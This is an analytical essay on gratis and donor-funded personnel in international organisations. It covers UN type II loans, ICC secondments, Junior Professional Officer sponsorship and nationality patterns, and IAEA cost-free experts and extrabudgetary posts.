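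The Secretary-General argued that a sudden large-scale withdrawal would seriously jeopardise the peacekeeping department, because many people on loan were doing mandated work. The Assembly had just ruled out using loaned staff for such work. The Secretary-General promised to extend or replace only those who met the expertise exception, and to stop the other loans by the end of 1999. But 182 of the 204 agreements were due to expire by the end of 1998, so the UN could have ended nearly all the loans by then if it had not renewed them. The later deadline left time to find replacements.

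The Group of 77 wanted the loans to end sooner. In June 1998 its journal reported that the Fifth Committee had agreed that UN staff should replace the people on loan by February 1999 (the Group of 77's *G-77 seeks to phase out "gratis personnel" as soon as possible*). In the same article, a delegate complained, "We are given different figures at different times", and the journal conservatively estimated the total at about 300. Different definitions may explain much of the gap between that estimate and the official 204, since adding the disaster assessment team alone would bring the November count to 284.

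Replacing loaned staff meant that member states had to pay for posts. The Secretary-General asked the Assembly to fund temporary posts at the tribunals in 1998. For peacekeeping, he planned to request more posts from July 1998 under the support account, which pays for headquarters staff through a levy on the missions' budgets, but in December 1997 he could not yet say how many he would need. When Cuba had asked in September about the cost of ending the loans, the UN's Controller said he saw no implications for the regular budget. His answer was accurate but not very informative, because the money for the replacements would come from other budgets that member states also had to fund.

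In October 1998 the number of loans was still falling, but the Assembly was unhappy with how the Secretariat was applying the limits. In resolution 53/11 (United Nations), it noted that the Secretary-General had failed to show how far staff on loan to peacekeeping had very specialised expertise that the UN lacked. It also noted ACABQ's finding that the two tribunals had accepted loans in breach of the 1997 resolution, which did not allow slow recruitment by the Secretariat as a reason for borrowing staff.

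The tribunals had found a gap in the rules, which did not provide for a court that has money for investigators but may take a year to hire them. The start-up exception no longer helps once the Assembly has decided the budget, and the expertise exception does not cover ordinary investigators, however urgently the court needs them. The Assembly responded that the UN should recruit faster. It took note of the Secretary-General's assurance that he would finish replacing loaned staff, including those at the tribunals, by 28 February 1999, and asked him to fill any new posts from as wide a range of countries as possible.

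### Type II loans today

The most recent figures are for 2022–2023, when the Secretariat had 355 people on type II loans. ACABQ reported that this was 193.4% more than in the previous two years, which implies about 121 people in 2020–2021. Some of the increase may be a recovery from the pandemic, which the Secretary-General gave as one reason for the overall rise in gratis personnel. For type II loans, he mainly cited a growing need for expertise that the UN lacked, for instance in teaching the use of heavy equipment and reducing the threat from improvised bombs.

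The 355 is not directly comparable with the 204 of November 1997, because the older figure counts people on a single day and the newer one counts everyone who served at any point in two years, even for a few weeks. The Secretariat had 36,757 staff at the end of 2023, so people on type II loans made up at most about 1% of its workforce. In 1996 they made up close to 30% of the peacekeeping department. They could still be concentrated in one office, which a count for the whole Secretariat would not show.

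The number of countries and other bodies lending technical cooperation experts or type II personnel grew from 19 to 57. People on type II loans came from 86 countries, up from 45 in 2014–2015. Roughly 45% of these people were from developing countries. There were 27 from Japan, 26 from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 22 from Germany and 15 from Brazil. Only three were American, although the United States had 37 people on loan in March 1997, excluding the Iraq commission.

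Donors sometimes lent people who were not their own nationals. Japan, Norway, Canada and Australia supplied a third of all technical cooperation and type II personnel, or about 157 people. Only 86 people in those two groups were nationals of the four countries, so the four must have supplied dozens of people from elsewhere. By late 1996, donors had sponsored just four people from developing countries through the UN's trust fund.

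ACABQ, which was trying to confine the loans in 1997, has responded to the growth by asking for more lenders. In January 2025 it said it trusted the Secretariat to make additional efforts to expand the donor base. Having more lenders answers Tanzania's complaint that only rich countries could take part, and it makes the UN less dependent on any one lender, but it does not make an individual loan any more necessary. ACABQ also repeated its general view that better planning should reduce the need for people who are not staff. The Secretariat told it that such people would remain an integral part of the workforce and might become more important in some areas.

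The Secretariat is reviewing its policy on gratis personnel, but its main personnel database does not record them consistently, so officials have to collect and check some of the data by hand. Figures for 2024–2025 should be due about now if the Secretary-General keeps to the timing of the last report. However, the UN Fifth Committee's *List of issues for the main part of the 81st session* (2026), which covers this autumn, does not include human resources management, the agenda item for these reports.

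### The 2026 budget cuts

The conditions that produced the loans of the 1990s have partly returned. The UN's Controller told member states that the 2026 budget abolished 2,900 positions (IISD). By October the Secretariat had lost 3,116 regular-budget posts, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres also proposed cutting the peacekeeping support account to 1,323 posts and positions (United Nations). Kofi Annan had planned to pay for the replacements from this account in 1998.

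A manager may have an approved post but no cash to pay someone to fill it. In July the Controller said that the regular budget had no cash beyond August unless more contributions arrived, and that the United States would end the year about $1.8 billion in arrears if it paid nothing more (Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026)). A manager who cannot pay for a post has a reason to welcome an officer whose government will pay.

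Abolishing a post may make a loan easier to justify than leaving it empty. If a post is authorised but vacant, borrowing someone to do the job clearly breaks the ban on substitutes. Once the Assembly has abolished the post, the loan has no post to substitute for. The expertise may also have left with the person who held it, so the department could say that the UN lacks it. The department would still have to explain why it did not need the skill on a continuing basis, which would be awkward if it had employed someone with that skill until the previous December. It would also have to deny that money was the reason.

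Some differences from the 1990s might keep borrowing down. The loans grew then because the Security Council was creating missions and tribunals faster than the Assembly funded posts for them. Now the UN is mainly under pressure to do less. A US State Department spokesman said in September that the drive for cuts had identified 4,000 positions that could go, and that Washington wanted the UN "doing less" and doing it better (IANS's *US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts* (2026)). If member states drop mandates along with the posts, loaned staff will have less work to do. The cuts may also be slowing. The Secretary-General's proposed budget for 2027 is only 1.2% smaller than the one for 2026, and in July the UN was not planning further layoffs for the time being (Swissinfo's *Pressure eased on UN layoffs, official says in Geneva* (2026)).

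The cuts probably renew the pressure to borrow staff, especially in offices that have lost specialists but kept their mandates. The available figures stop at the end of 2023, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the UN has borrowed more staff in response. At the current pace of reporting, the Assembly would not see the figures for 2026 until late 2028.

### The International Criminal Court

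The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague adopted the UN's limits, although it is not part of the UN, and then came under the same strain as the tribunals of the 1990s. Article 44(4) of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, allows the court to use gratis personnel only "in exceptional circumstances". Only member states, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations may offer them, which excludes the governments of the United States, Russia and China because they have not joined the court.

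The International Criminal Court's Assembly of States Parties adopted detailed rules in its *Guidelines for the selection and engagement of gratis personnel* (2005). Amnesty International's *Secondments of investigators to the OTP* (Office of the Prosecutor) explains that these largely follow the UN's 1999 instruction. But they include only the expertise exception, which lets the court borrow people for very specialised functions that it does not need on a continuing basis. They have no start-up exception for a sudden new investigation.

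In early 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the prosecutor announced an investigation there and asked governments to lend national experts. The court calls these loans secondments. By May, 21 states had said they were willing. That month the prosecutor sent 42 investigators, forensic experts and support staff to Ukraine (Parliamentarians for Global Action), including what he called a significant number of Dutch national experts. By late September, states had committed 74 experts for all the court's investigations, not just Ukraine. According to a later vacancy notice from the Office of the Prosecutor, more than 120 have served since March 2022.

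The prosecutor had good reason to want help, since independent experts had found in 2020 that the court's investigation division had 87 fewer full-time staff than it needed for its basic work. But that shortage also makes the loans hard to fit within the guidelines. By September 2022 states had committed 74 experts, close to the number of missing staff, which looks more like filling a general shortage than borrowing a rare skill. The prosecutor said that the mission was too important and urgent to be "held hostage to lack of means", but a legal commentary that Amnesty cites takes the view that budget difficulties alone do not justify using gratis personnel.

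Too little was public for Amnesty to conclude that the court had broken its rules. The prosecutor had not said publicly which skills his office lacked, why he could not hire staff instead, or how long the loans would last. But the states' announcements raised doubts, because the court already employed people with the skills they were offering. Canada authorised an increase from three to ten police investigators and other law enforcement experts, and Britain offered seven lawyers with expertise in international criminal law and the handling of evidence.

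Amnesty worried more about which cases would get the help. States are likely to lend investigators when a case suits their interests, so Ukraine could get a large team while other investigations have only small ones. The court would then look partial even if every loaned investigator were impartial. Amnesty warned that a Ukraine team full of people from NATO countries would encourage claims that the court was NATO's legal arm. The court's safeguards were an oath, a confidentiality undertaking and a rule that people on loan report to the head of their team. These address individual conduct but cannot correct an imbalance in what governments choose to offer. The court said it assigned people according to the office's needs, but that helps only if lenders do not attach conditions about where their experts work.

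Amnesty suggested that the court adopt a version of the UN's start-up exception as a last resort when the prosecutor has no money to hire staff for a new investigation and has exhausted the court's contingency fund. It also wanted the prosecutor to justify the loans publicly every year. This seems better than stretching the word "specialised" to cover ordinary investigators, because the court would acknowledge that it lacks capacity and would put a time limit on the loans.

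More recent requests may be more precise. The *Secondment Specialised Profiles Needs Assessment 2026* (2026) refers only to "the Court", but its language requirements match the ICC's. It lists, among others, two analysts of aerial and satellite images, one analyst to combine intelligence from all sources, and six cyber forensic investigators. These roles are much closer to the specialised functions in the guidelines than those in a general call for investigators, although a court that regularly handles digital evidence will need cyber forensics permanently. The list also includes requests for people with police, intelligence or military backgrounds. They are likely to have skills the court lacks, but many of them will return to employers with a strong interest in the court's information.

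## Junior Professional Officers

The 1997 limits on type II loans did not apply to Junior Professional Officers (JPOs), whom the UN Secretariat also calls associate experts. Many JPOs stay on at the agency after their government stops funding them, so the scheme affects who becomes an international official.

### Origins and the 2008 review

The Netherlands began the scheme in 1954 by offering young graduates, free of charge, to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Other governments and agencies wanted something similar, and in 1961 the UN's Economic and Social Council set general terms. The Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews management across the UN system, published a review of the programmes in 2008. *Junior Professional Officer/Associate Expert/Associate Professional Officer Programmes in United Nations System Organizations* (Posta and Terzi, 2008) explains that the 1961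 resolution treated the graduates as volunteers for technical assistance in developing countries. The resolution put them under the staff rules, made their governments pay all identifiable costs, and kept them out of established posts at headquarters.

By 2007 the scheme had outgrown those terms. At the end of that year, 20 organisations employed 933 JPOs, who cost donors about $100 million a year. They were equivalent to about 4% of the UN system's 21,712 professional staff, but about a third of the 2,839 people in its two lowest professional grades. In the 12 organisations with the largest schemes, 361 of 899 JPOs worked at headquarters. Some worked on peace and security or human rights rather than technical assistance. No governing body had reviewed the scheme since it began.

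Posta and Terzi judged the scheme a success and reported that agencies, donors and JPOs were all very satisfied with it. All three benefit from the scheme, so their satisfaction is limited evidence of its success. Most other member states, including the developing countries where many JPOs worked, had no part in the talks between donors and agencies.

The inspectors mainly criticized how agencies handled priorities. Agencies asked for at least three times as many JPOs as donors would fund, and in some cases at least seven times as many, then welcomed almost any offer. Few checked whether their requests matched their own priorities, although UNICEF and FAO paid some attention to this. The inspectors had the impression that the large donors were more systematic than the agencies about checking whether the scheme served its purpose.

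### How a government sponsors a JPO

In the Secretariat, the Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) runs the scheme under bilateral agreements with about 40 governments. Only 28 had anyone in post in February 2024, according to UN DESA's *UN JPO Programme* (2024). A UN office that wants a JPO writes a job description, and UN DESA adds it to a catalogue for donors. A government reserves a post it likes, advertises it at home, and sends the UN a shortlist. UN DESA checks the candidates' eligibility. The UN office then interviews them, sometimes together with the donor, and ranks those it would accept. The UN makes the appointment after the donor has confirmed the chosen candidate's availability and sent the money.

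The donor chooses the post and draws up a shortlist, usually only of its own nationals, and the UN office makes the final selection. One UN DESA vacancy sponsored by South Korea, for example, is open only to Korean citizens. The UN office can reject a weak candidate, but it cannot compare the shortlist with applicants from the rest of the world. In 2008 one country put forward a single candidate instead of a shortlist, and a second if the agency refused the first.

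JPOs in the Secretariat get a one-year fixed-term contract, usually at P-2, a junior professional grade. The UN normally renews it once, and a few donors pay for three or four years, according to UN DESA's *UN Junior Professional Officers (JPO) Programme Handbook* (2024). The donor covers all direct staffing costs, which average between $320,000 and $450,000 for two years. The host office provides supervision, a desk and a computer. Agencies also charge donors a standard 12% for administration.

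The UN Development Programme (UNDP) runs its own scheme, in which the sponsoring government stays involved after the JPO is appointed. UNDP's *Junior Professional Officer Programme* (2025) applies the usual ban on outside instructions, but every extension needs the government's agreement, and UNDP sends the government an evaluation of the JPO with the request. UNDP may also let a JPO take unpaid leave from a government job, but it has no say in the terms of their return. A JPO on such leave depends on the same government for both a contract extension and the job they return to. This is close to the position that worried Hammarskjöld, even though the JPO is formally a UN official.

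When the contract ends, the JPO has no right to another post. At UNDP, JPOs can start applying for regular posts after 15 months. They can apply for posts reserved for internal candidates only if UNDP ran their recruitment itself or shared it with the government. If the government handled everything up to the final selection, the JPO has to apply as an external candidate. The rule is sensible because it gives a government that wants its nationals to have UN careers a reason to share control of recruitment.

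### Who pays, and for whom

ACABQ reports that 684 people worked as JPOs in the Secretariat at some point in 2022 and 2023. Far fewer served at any one time. In February 2024, the Secretariat's scheme had 380 people, including a small number of more experienced assistants to the UN's senior officials in individual countries. The largest sponsors in 2022 and 2023 were Germany (107), China (70), Italy (68), France (55) and Japan (54). The United States sponsored 26 and Russia nine.

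The regional balance has changed considerably in ten years:

| Region of nationality | Share of JPOs, 2014–2015 | Share of JPOs, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 88.4% | 63.7% |
| Asia-Pacific | 11.3% | 32.0% |
| Africa | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Eastern Europe | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The pool has become more diverse mainly because more Asian governments sponsor JPOs. China, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia account for 184 of the 219 JPOs from the Asia-Pacific group. The UN classes 142 of the 684 JPOs as nationals of developing countries, but their own governments sponsored 115 of them, chiefly China, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. No one from Latin America or the Caribbean served as a JPO in the Secretariat in those two years, although Brazil alone had 83 interns there.

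The other 27 were nationals of poorer countries whom European governments sponsored. The Netherlands paid for 21 of them, from countries including Bangladesh, Nepal and Uganda, and they made up more than half of its 38 JPOs. Italy paid for five, and Belgium for one. Of the 16 Africans who served as JPOs, 14 were in this group. The Netherlands has opened half of its JPO posts to candidates from developing countries since 2004, but with restrictions. UNDP's *List of eligible countries for funding of the Netherlands sponsored JPO positions* (2024) requires foreign candidates to come from listed countries and any country-office post to be in a listed country.

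These 27 people are 4% of the total, too few to offset the advantage of countries that can pay. Posta and Terzi wanted much more sponsorship of this kind. They suggested a trust fund open to foundations, companies and development banks, and asked the UN to tell rich donors to set aside part of their JPO money for candidates from developing countries. They also described a different approach, in which agencies use their regular budgets to hire young professionals from countries with few or no nationals on staff. FAO had hired 150 people this way since 1995. This approach needs no sponsor, but member states pay for it through their assessed contributions.

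### A place in the queue

Over the ten years to the end of 2023, the Secretariat engaged 2,612 JPOs, and 966 of them (37%) became staff. That share excludes those who went to other agencies, and it will rise as people who were still JPOs in 2023 find jobs. UNDP says that over 57% of its JPOs in the past 20 years have continued to work in the UN system. Of the 966 who joined the Secretariat's staff, 87.9% came from developed countries, much as one would expect from the list of sponsors.

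A donor can influence who works at the UN through JPO posts without giving anyone an order. It pays for a post open only to its own nationals, and the person appointed gets two years of experience, good appraisals and managers who know their work. That person then competes for a regular job against people who have none of these advantages. The competition may be fair, and the former JPO may well be the best candidate. About three-quarters of the JPOs whom the Secretariat took on as regular staff were appointed at P-3, a grade above the usual JPO level. JPOs who joined the staff were generally younger than other entrants at the same grade.

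At a conversion rate of 37%, a sponsor spends very roughly $0.9 million to $1.2 million on JPOs for each one who joins the Secretariat's staff. The UN then pays the salary, from whatever funds support the post. This estimate overstates what a sponsor gets if its only aim is to place its nationals, because some of them would have won a UN job anyway. Sponsors attract between 10 and 140 eligible applicants per post, so the people they send are unusually strong. But the estimate also leaves out the two years of work the UN receives from each JPO, including those who leave.

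Managers told Posta and Terzi that donors had more than once offered to fund a JPO for another year if the agency promised them a regular post afterwards. The inspectors called this a clear violation of the rules on open competition. UNDP now requires a competitive process before a JPO can move into a regular post, even at the same grade.

Sponsoring JPOs may do little to improve a government's official share of UN staff. Only 3.3% of the 966 converts, or about 32 people, joined on terms that count towards their country's desirable range. About 13 of the 32 came from underrepresented countries and 11 from overrepresented ones. The other 934 or so converts did not count towards their country's total, so the rule on geographical distribution did little to limit the advantage sponsorship gave them.

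### The case for paying, and the replies

American advocates of the scheme are open about wanting influence. In *Why U.S. Junior Professionals in the UN Still Matter*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Allison Lombardo and Ella Lipin, a former State Department official, call JPOs one of the most reliable ways to quickly improve a country's representation. They argue that staff help to shape the UN's decisions and norms, and that JPOs eventually supply candidates for its leadership. They also say that JPOs act as independent international civil servants. The claims about influence and independence are hard to accept fully together, because if JPOs are as independent as the rules require, a government gains much less from sponsoring them than the case for influence suggests.

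The two claims are compatible if influence works through outlook and personal contacts. An official can follow every rule and still find some arguments more natural than others, or return a compatriot's call a little sooner. CSIS says that past anecdotes suggest reform goes more smoothly when UN counterparts are compatriots, but this is thin evidence. CSIS's main example of national influence is the International Telecommunication Union, which revised historical documents to read "Taiwan, Province of China" while a Chinese national, Zhao Houlin, led it. That example involves the head of an agency, so it is little guide to what a P-2 can do. Neither CSIS nor the 2008 review gives a case of a JPO acting on a sponsor's orders.

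A sponsor can, however, choose people for their loyalty before the agency sees them. The China Scholarship Council's *2023 年与联合国教科文组织初级专业人员（JPO）合作项目* invited applications for seven JPO posts at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Applicants had to love the socialist motherland, have sound political qualities and be committed to serving their country. Those applying from within China had to be regular employees of ministries, universities, companies or similar bodies. UNESCO can test shortlisted candidates for competence, but it cannot consider anyone the political criteria excluded. These criteria are in tension with a UN oath to serve only the organisation. They do not show how the successful candidates behaved once they arrived, though, and many patriotic people make impartial officials.

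Defenders of the scheme can reply that JPOs are too junior to do much harm. UNDP says they should not supervise anyone, and they have agency contracts, agency managers and access to the UN's internal courts. This is a fairly good answer while they are JPOs, but it becomes weaker as they are promoted. In 2008 UNDP reported that former JPOs made up more than 20% of its professional staff and one in three of the UN's resident coordinators, who lead its work in individual countries. By the time they reach these posts, though, their original sponsor no longer pays them or decides on their contracts, so they depend less on a government than an officer on loan at any grade does.

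Junior staff can also do sensitive work. The Joint Inspection Unit, which scrutinises the rest of the UN system, has hosted JPOs since 2014. According to the unit's *Developing the Next Generation of Oversight Professionals*, their sponsors have included the United States, Russia, Germany, Japan and four other countries. These JPOs take part in reviews from scoping to drafting the final report, and help gather the evidence behind the recommendations. The unit mentions no problem with any of them, and its sponsors' differing interests probably help. But if it repeats its 2008 review, which found the agencies too ready to accept whatever donors offered, it will be judging a scheme from which it now benefits.

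The argument about age is stronger. The average age of Secretariat staff had risen to 47.3 by the end of 2023, according to ACABQ, while 71.1% of the JPOs who became staff were between 25 and 34. The UN needs younger staff, and JPOs are a quick way to find them. In 2008 an agency could usually get a JPO within a year of identifying the need, much faster than it could obtain a new budgeted post. But the need for younger staff does not explain why most of those recruited should come from donor countries, since the UN could recruit young people from anywhere if its member states funded the posts.

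### Sponsorship in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent change is in the United States. It tripled its JPOs over several years, to 147 across the UN system in 2023, partly to compete with China. In the four UN organisations in one study, the number of Chinese JPOs grew from none in 2015 to 49 in 2022. In the 2024 budget, Congress set aside $5 million for American JPOs in one of several accounts that paid for them. Congress cancelled what remained in that account in 2025, and the administration requested no money for the account in 2026. CSIS expected "few to no" American JPOs as a result, and urged Congress to provide $35 million a year.

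That was a forecast, made while the 2026 budget was still undecided. The effect would take time to show because JPOs already in post can finish their terms. In August 2025 the Secretariat's scheme still had nearly 400 JPOs from nearly 30 countries. The United States has sponsored few JPOs in the Secretariat, so its withdrawal would matter more in the humanitarian agencies, where it had placed most of its JPOs until recently, and at the International Atomic Energy Agency, where the State Department had paid for Americans to work on nuclear security.

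Some European sponsors have carried on much as before. Italy offered 47 positions in 2026, compared with 56 in the 2025 edition and 46 in the 2024 edition, according to UN DESA's *Opening of the Call for Applications for the Italian Junior Professional Officers* (2026). Two of the 47 were for candidates from developing countries. *Netherlands-Sponsored UN JPO Vacancies 2026* (2026), from the jobs site Opportunities for Youth, listed about 30 new Dutch-funded posts for the first three months of the year. If the United States leaves and the others stay, fewer sponsors will fund the next group of JPOs, and China's share will probably be higher.

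The UN's budget cuts may have made a sponsored place less likely to lead to a career. Posta and Terzi found that a shortage of entry-level posts was the main obstacle to keeping JPOs, and the Secretariat has since abolished thousands of posts. They also found that tight budgets made managers keener to have JPOs, including for core work. Under UNDP's rules, JPOs should not replace regular staff, but an office that has just lost a P-2 post can still ask for a JPO with a somewhat different job description, leaving a donor to decide whether the work gets done.

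## Cost-free experts and donor-paid posts at the International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA's cost-free experts are experienced specialists, unlike JPOs, who are at the start of their careers. Donors also fund extrabudgetary posts at the agency. They have less say over who is hired for these posts, but a great deal of say over which work gets done.

### Three types of cost-free expert

The IAEA takes cost-free experts when its own staff lack a skill or when its regular budget cannot pay for the job, according to its 2019 leaflet for member states, *Cost-Free Experts*. The UN's 1997 ban on borrowing staff for financial reasons does not bind the IAEA, which is an autonomous organisation.

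The agency and the donor state negotiate which of three types of arrangement to use:

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the expert | The Director General, as a member of staff | The agency, under a special service agreement | The agency, under a special service agreement |
| Who pays | The agency, with money from the donor state | The donor, directly | The agency and the donor share the cost |
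| Whose rules apply | The agency's staff rules | The terms of the agreement | The terms of the agreement |
| Candidates the state proposes | At least three | One | One |
| Longest service | Seven years, including any other agency jobs | Three years | Three years |
| Access to confidential safeguards information | Yes, if the job requires it | No | No |

A type A expert is legally an international civil servant, with a grade from P-3 to P-5 and the usual ban on taking outside instructions. Type B is much closer to a UN type II loan, because the expert's salary is paid directly from the home country and the agency owes nothing to the expert or the donor. The agency also uses special service agreements for consultants, who are not staff. Type C is for donors in developing countries with non-convertible currencies, which allows some poorer governments to take part.

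The rule on confidential information applies to the Department of Safeguards. The agency's agreements with the states it inspects require it to protect what it learns from inspections, so it gives access only to experts it has appointed as staff. The UN's 1999 instruction on loans has no equivalent rule. The IAEA's rule gives the Director General more authority over an expert who sees secrets, but does not affect where that expert works afterwards, which for a nuclear specialist may well be a government laboratory.

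Type A experts also may not manage, supervise, represent the agency, formulate policy or make decisions. This rule would have addressed one of the main complaints at the UN in 1997, that people on loan were running units of the Secretariat. It does less to prevent indirect influence, because decision-makers still rely on the experts' analysis.

### From a request to an expert at work

If the Department of Safeguards needs someone who can interpret satellite images of nuclear sites but has no post to offer, the agency writes to governments that might pay, enclosing a job description and a rough cost estimate. An interested government looks for candidates at home and puts forward at least three. They apply through the agency's recruitment system, and the agency checks that they are qualified. A P-4 specialist, for example, needs an advanced degree and at least seven years of relevant experience.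 The agency interviews the eligible candidates and tells the government the result.

The government then sends a formal pledge and the money, and the agency makes the job offer only after the money arrives. The first contract lasts one or two years. It can be extended only if the department still needs the work, the expert has performed well, and the donor agrees. A government that dislikes an expert's work can therefore end the assignment by declining to pay for another year. This is slower than the month's notice a lender can give under the UN's rules, but it still gives the expert a reason to keep the government happy.

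Sometimes the government starts the process by telling a senior official that it would like to fund an expert in a particular programme. If the agency's review finds that the programme needs one, the agency sends the government a formal letter requesting the expert, much as it would if the idea had been its own. This makes it hard to tell from the letters alone which experts the agency had wanted from the start.

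How strict this review is matters because a manager with an understaffed programme can nearly always find a use for another specialist. IAEA officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that donors may create, for their own people, cost-free expert positions that do not meet the needs of the nuclear security division. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2019) reports this complaint without examples or a count, but the complaint suggests that the review lets some unneeded posts through.

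### Safeguards support programmes

Many governments support the agency's safeguards work through a member state support programme, a standing arrangement for providing research, equipment, training or experts. These programmes date from 1977, and 23 existed in 2023, according to Mayhew and Kirsten's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, a guide from a Vienna research centre. The United States set up the first programme, whose technical office, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, has also recruited Americans for cost-free posts. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, separately lends staff to the agency.

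A support programme suits work that the agency needs but could not easily do alone. Developing a tamper-proof camera or a better way to measure plutonium takes laboratories, nuclear material and years of experience, and states with large nuclear industries already have all three. The agency would need to spend a great deal to build the same capacity, and might use parts of it only occasionally.

Mayhew and Kirsten explain that the regular budget must fund inspections, while donors can pay for research and training. A government therefore cannot buy extra inspections of a rival or sponsor the inspectors who visit its own plants. The rule is expensive for the members as a whole. Safeguards took €164.4 million in 2024, about 40% of regular-budget spending, and the agency has to find this money even when other programmes are short.

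Donors can still influence how inspectors work. If several governments pay to develop satellite analysis and none pays for a new kind of seal, the agency will probably become better at satellite analysis. To limit this influence, the agency publishes lists of what its safeguards department needs, and donors often base their earmarked gifts on them. The lists keep the money on useful projects, but donors still choose which needs to meet first.

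### What the staffing figures leave out

The agency's public reports make it hard to tell how many people work under these arrangements. IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) gives the nationality of 1,136 professional and senior staff as of June 2025, all of them in regular-budget posts. A companion report on women in the secretariat includes people in extrabudgetary posts in its percentages, but IAEA statisticians left out cost-free experts and junior professional officers (JPOs). General information on cost-free experts is on a portal for member states. Governments funded a total of 57 JPOs over the two years to June 2025, and 16 states had agreements to provide them.

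The omission matters more at the IAEA because its founding treaty, the Statute, gives states that pay more some claim to more jobs. The Statute follows the UN Charter on merit and geography, but it also requires "due regard" to members' contributions. The agency compares each region's share of regular staff with its share of the regular budget. By this measure, North America was 31 people short in June 2025 and the Far East was 52 short.

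Those shortfalls may be smaller in practice because the United States, China, Japan and South Korea all sponsor JPOs, and the United States also supplies cost-free experts, none of whom count as regular staff. Developing countries had 34.9% of the regular professional posts, but their share of everyone working at the agency is lower if most cost-free experts come from richer countries, as seems likely given who can pay for them.

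### Posts that donors pay for

The agency itself recruits the holders of extrabudgetary posts, which avoids most of the problems of divided loyalty that come with a loan. The donor, however, controls the purpose of the money. If a government gives €1 million for training border guards to detect radioactive material, the gift creates work for trainers, and the agency cannot move the money to an office that is short of lawyers.

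Most of the agency's revenue still comes from assessed contributions, which members are obliged to pay. In 2024 these came to €423.3 million out of €724.1 million, or 58%, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025). Voluntary contributions have fallen for two years running. The 2025 figures below come from a Group of 77 statement on that year's accounts (2026), except for the voluntary total, which is calculated from the percentage given in the statement.

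| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue (€ million) | 738.2 | 724.1 | 708.2 |
| Voluntary contributions (€ million) | 292.9 | 258.6 | about 246 |
| Voluntary share | 39.7% | 35.7% | 34.7% |

These shares overstate how much donors can direct. The voluntary total includes the Technical Cooperation Fund, which pays for nuclear projects in developing countries and has a contribution target for each member. In 2024 it also included €10.2 million of gifts in kind, mostly the free use of buildings. Money that governments give for particular work at headquarters goes mainly into the separate Extrabudgetary Programme Fund, which had revenue of €147.1 million in 2024.

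Gifts of money fell by 11.4% in 2024, but the wage bill rose by 14.6%, to €397 million. The agency lists more extrabudgetary posts, higher pay scales and more untaken leave among the main reasons. Part of the rise is due to a one-off change to staff health insurance that had cut costs by €20.5 million in 2023. Without that change, the wage bill would have grown by about 8%. The accounts do not break down this remaining growth by cause, so it is unclear how much the new posts contributed.

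Hiring more people while contributions are falling can be reasonable, since donors often pay in one year for work that the agency does over the next two or three. But judging from changes in the accounts, the Extrabudgetary Programme Fund seems to have taken in roughly €68 million more than it spent in 2023 and only €6 million more in 2024. Voluntary contributions then fell by about another €13 million in 2025. If most of that fall hit this fund and spending stayed level, the fund was already drawing on its savings.

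### When a large donor stops paying

The source of the money matters as much as the amount. Suppose a division has 100 posts, the regular budget pays for 22 and donors pay for 78, with one government funding 40% of the donor-paid posts, or 31 of them. If that government stops paying, the division is left with 69 posts. To restore the other 31, the remaining donors would have to give about two-thirds more, or the members would have to increase the division's regular budget by about 140%.

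If the proportions were reversed, the regular budget would pay for 78 posts and donors for 22. The same government, still paying for 40% of the donor-funded posts, would support only nine. The members could replace the funding for all nine by raising the division's regular budget by about 12%. That would still be difficult to get approved in an agency with a frozen budget, but it is conceivable.

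The first division is modelled on the agency's nuclear security work, where donors provided 78% of the money, according to GAO's 2019 report. Donors may have funded a different share of its posts. The 40% is invented, although a few governments do give many agencies much more than other governments do.

The division would also lose posts it would rather keep, because the donor's past choices would determine which 31 were cut. A manager making cuts can normally choose the least useful posts. Earmarking would also prevent the manager from using another donor's money to save the best ones. A donor that stops giving owes the agency nothing, whereas a member that stops paying its assessed contribution runs up a debt and can lose its vote once it is more than two years behind.

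Relying on donor-funded posts can cause staffing problems even while donors keep paying. IAEA officials told GAO that people in extrabudgetary posts tend to look for more secure regular-budget jobs elsewhere in the agency, which makes it harder for the nuclear security division to recruit and keep staff. Such jobs have since become scarcer. In June 2025, 199 of the agency's 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier, and the agency had delayed filling some of them to save money.

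### How donors came to pay for nuclear security

Nuclear security means protecting nuclear and other radioactive material from theft, and nuclear plants from sabotage. It differs from safeguards, which check whether a government is diverting its own material to weapons. The agency writes guidance, trains guards and customs officers, and sends experts to review countries' security measures on request. It had done some of this since the 1970s, but the work grew quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

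According to Mayhew and Kirsten, members considered four ways to pay for the expansion in 2002: an increase in the regular budget, a special fund with assessed contributions, a voluntary fund with a suggested amount for each state, and a voluntary fund with no suggested amounts. They chose the last, which was the least demanding. Some members thought at the time that nuclear security would eventually need predictable, assessed funding, but the membership as a whole has never agreed.

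Their disagreement is about more than money. Officials and experts told GAO that some states resist a larger role for the agency in nuclear security for several reasons. The agency's Statute does not mention nuclear security. Some governments consider it a purely national matter, and IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) accepts that responsibility for security "rests entirely" with each state. Others fear that security requirements could become a condition for help with civilian nuclear power, or that security will take money from that help. Some oppose the security programme partly because they are frustrated that the nuclear-armed states have not disarmed.

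The Nuclear Security Summits, meetings of world leaders that the United States began in 2010, caused another grievance. They had about 50 invited participants, far fewer than the IAEA had members by 2016. That year the last summit produced an action plan for the IAEA, and some of the states left out did not see why the agency should carry out a plan they had not helped write. Their objection is reasonable, and donor money makes it more serious because the summit countries could pay for much of the plan without first persuading the others.

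GAO interviewed officials from 12 member states, but few of the states that had publicly opposed the agency's security work replied to its requests. Most of what it reports about those states' motives therefore comes from people who disagree with them.

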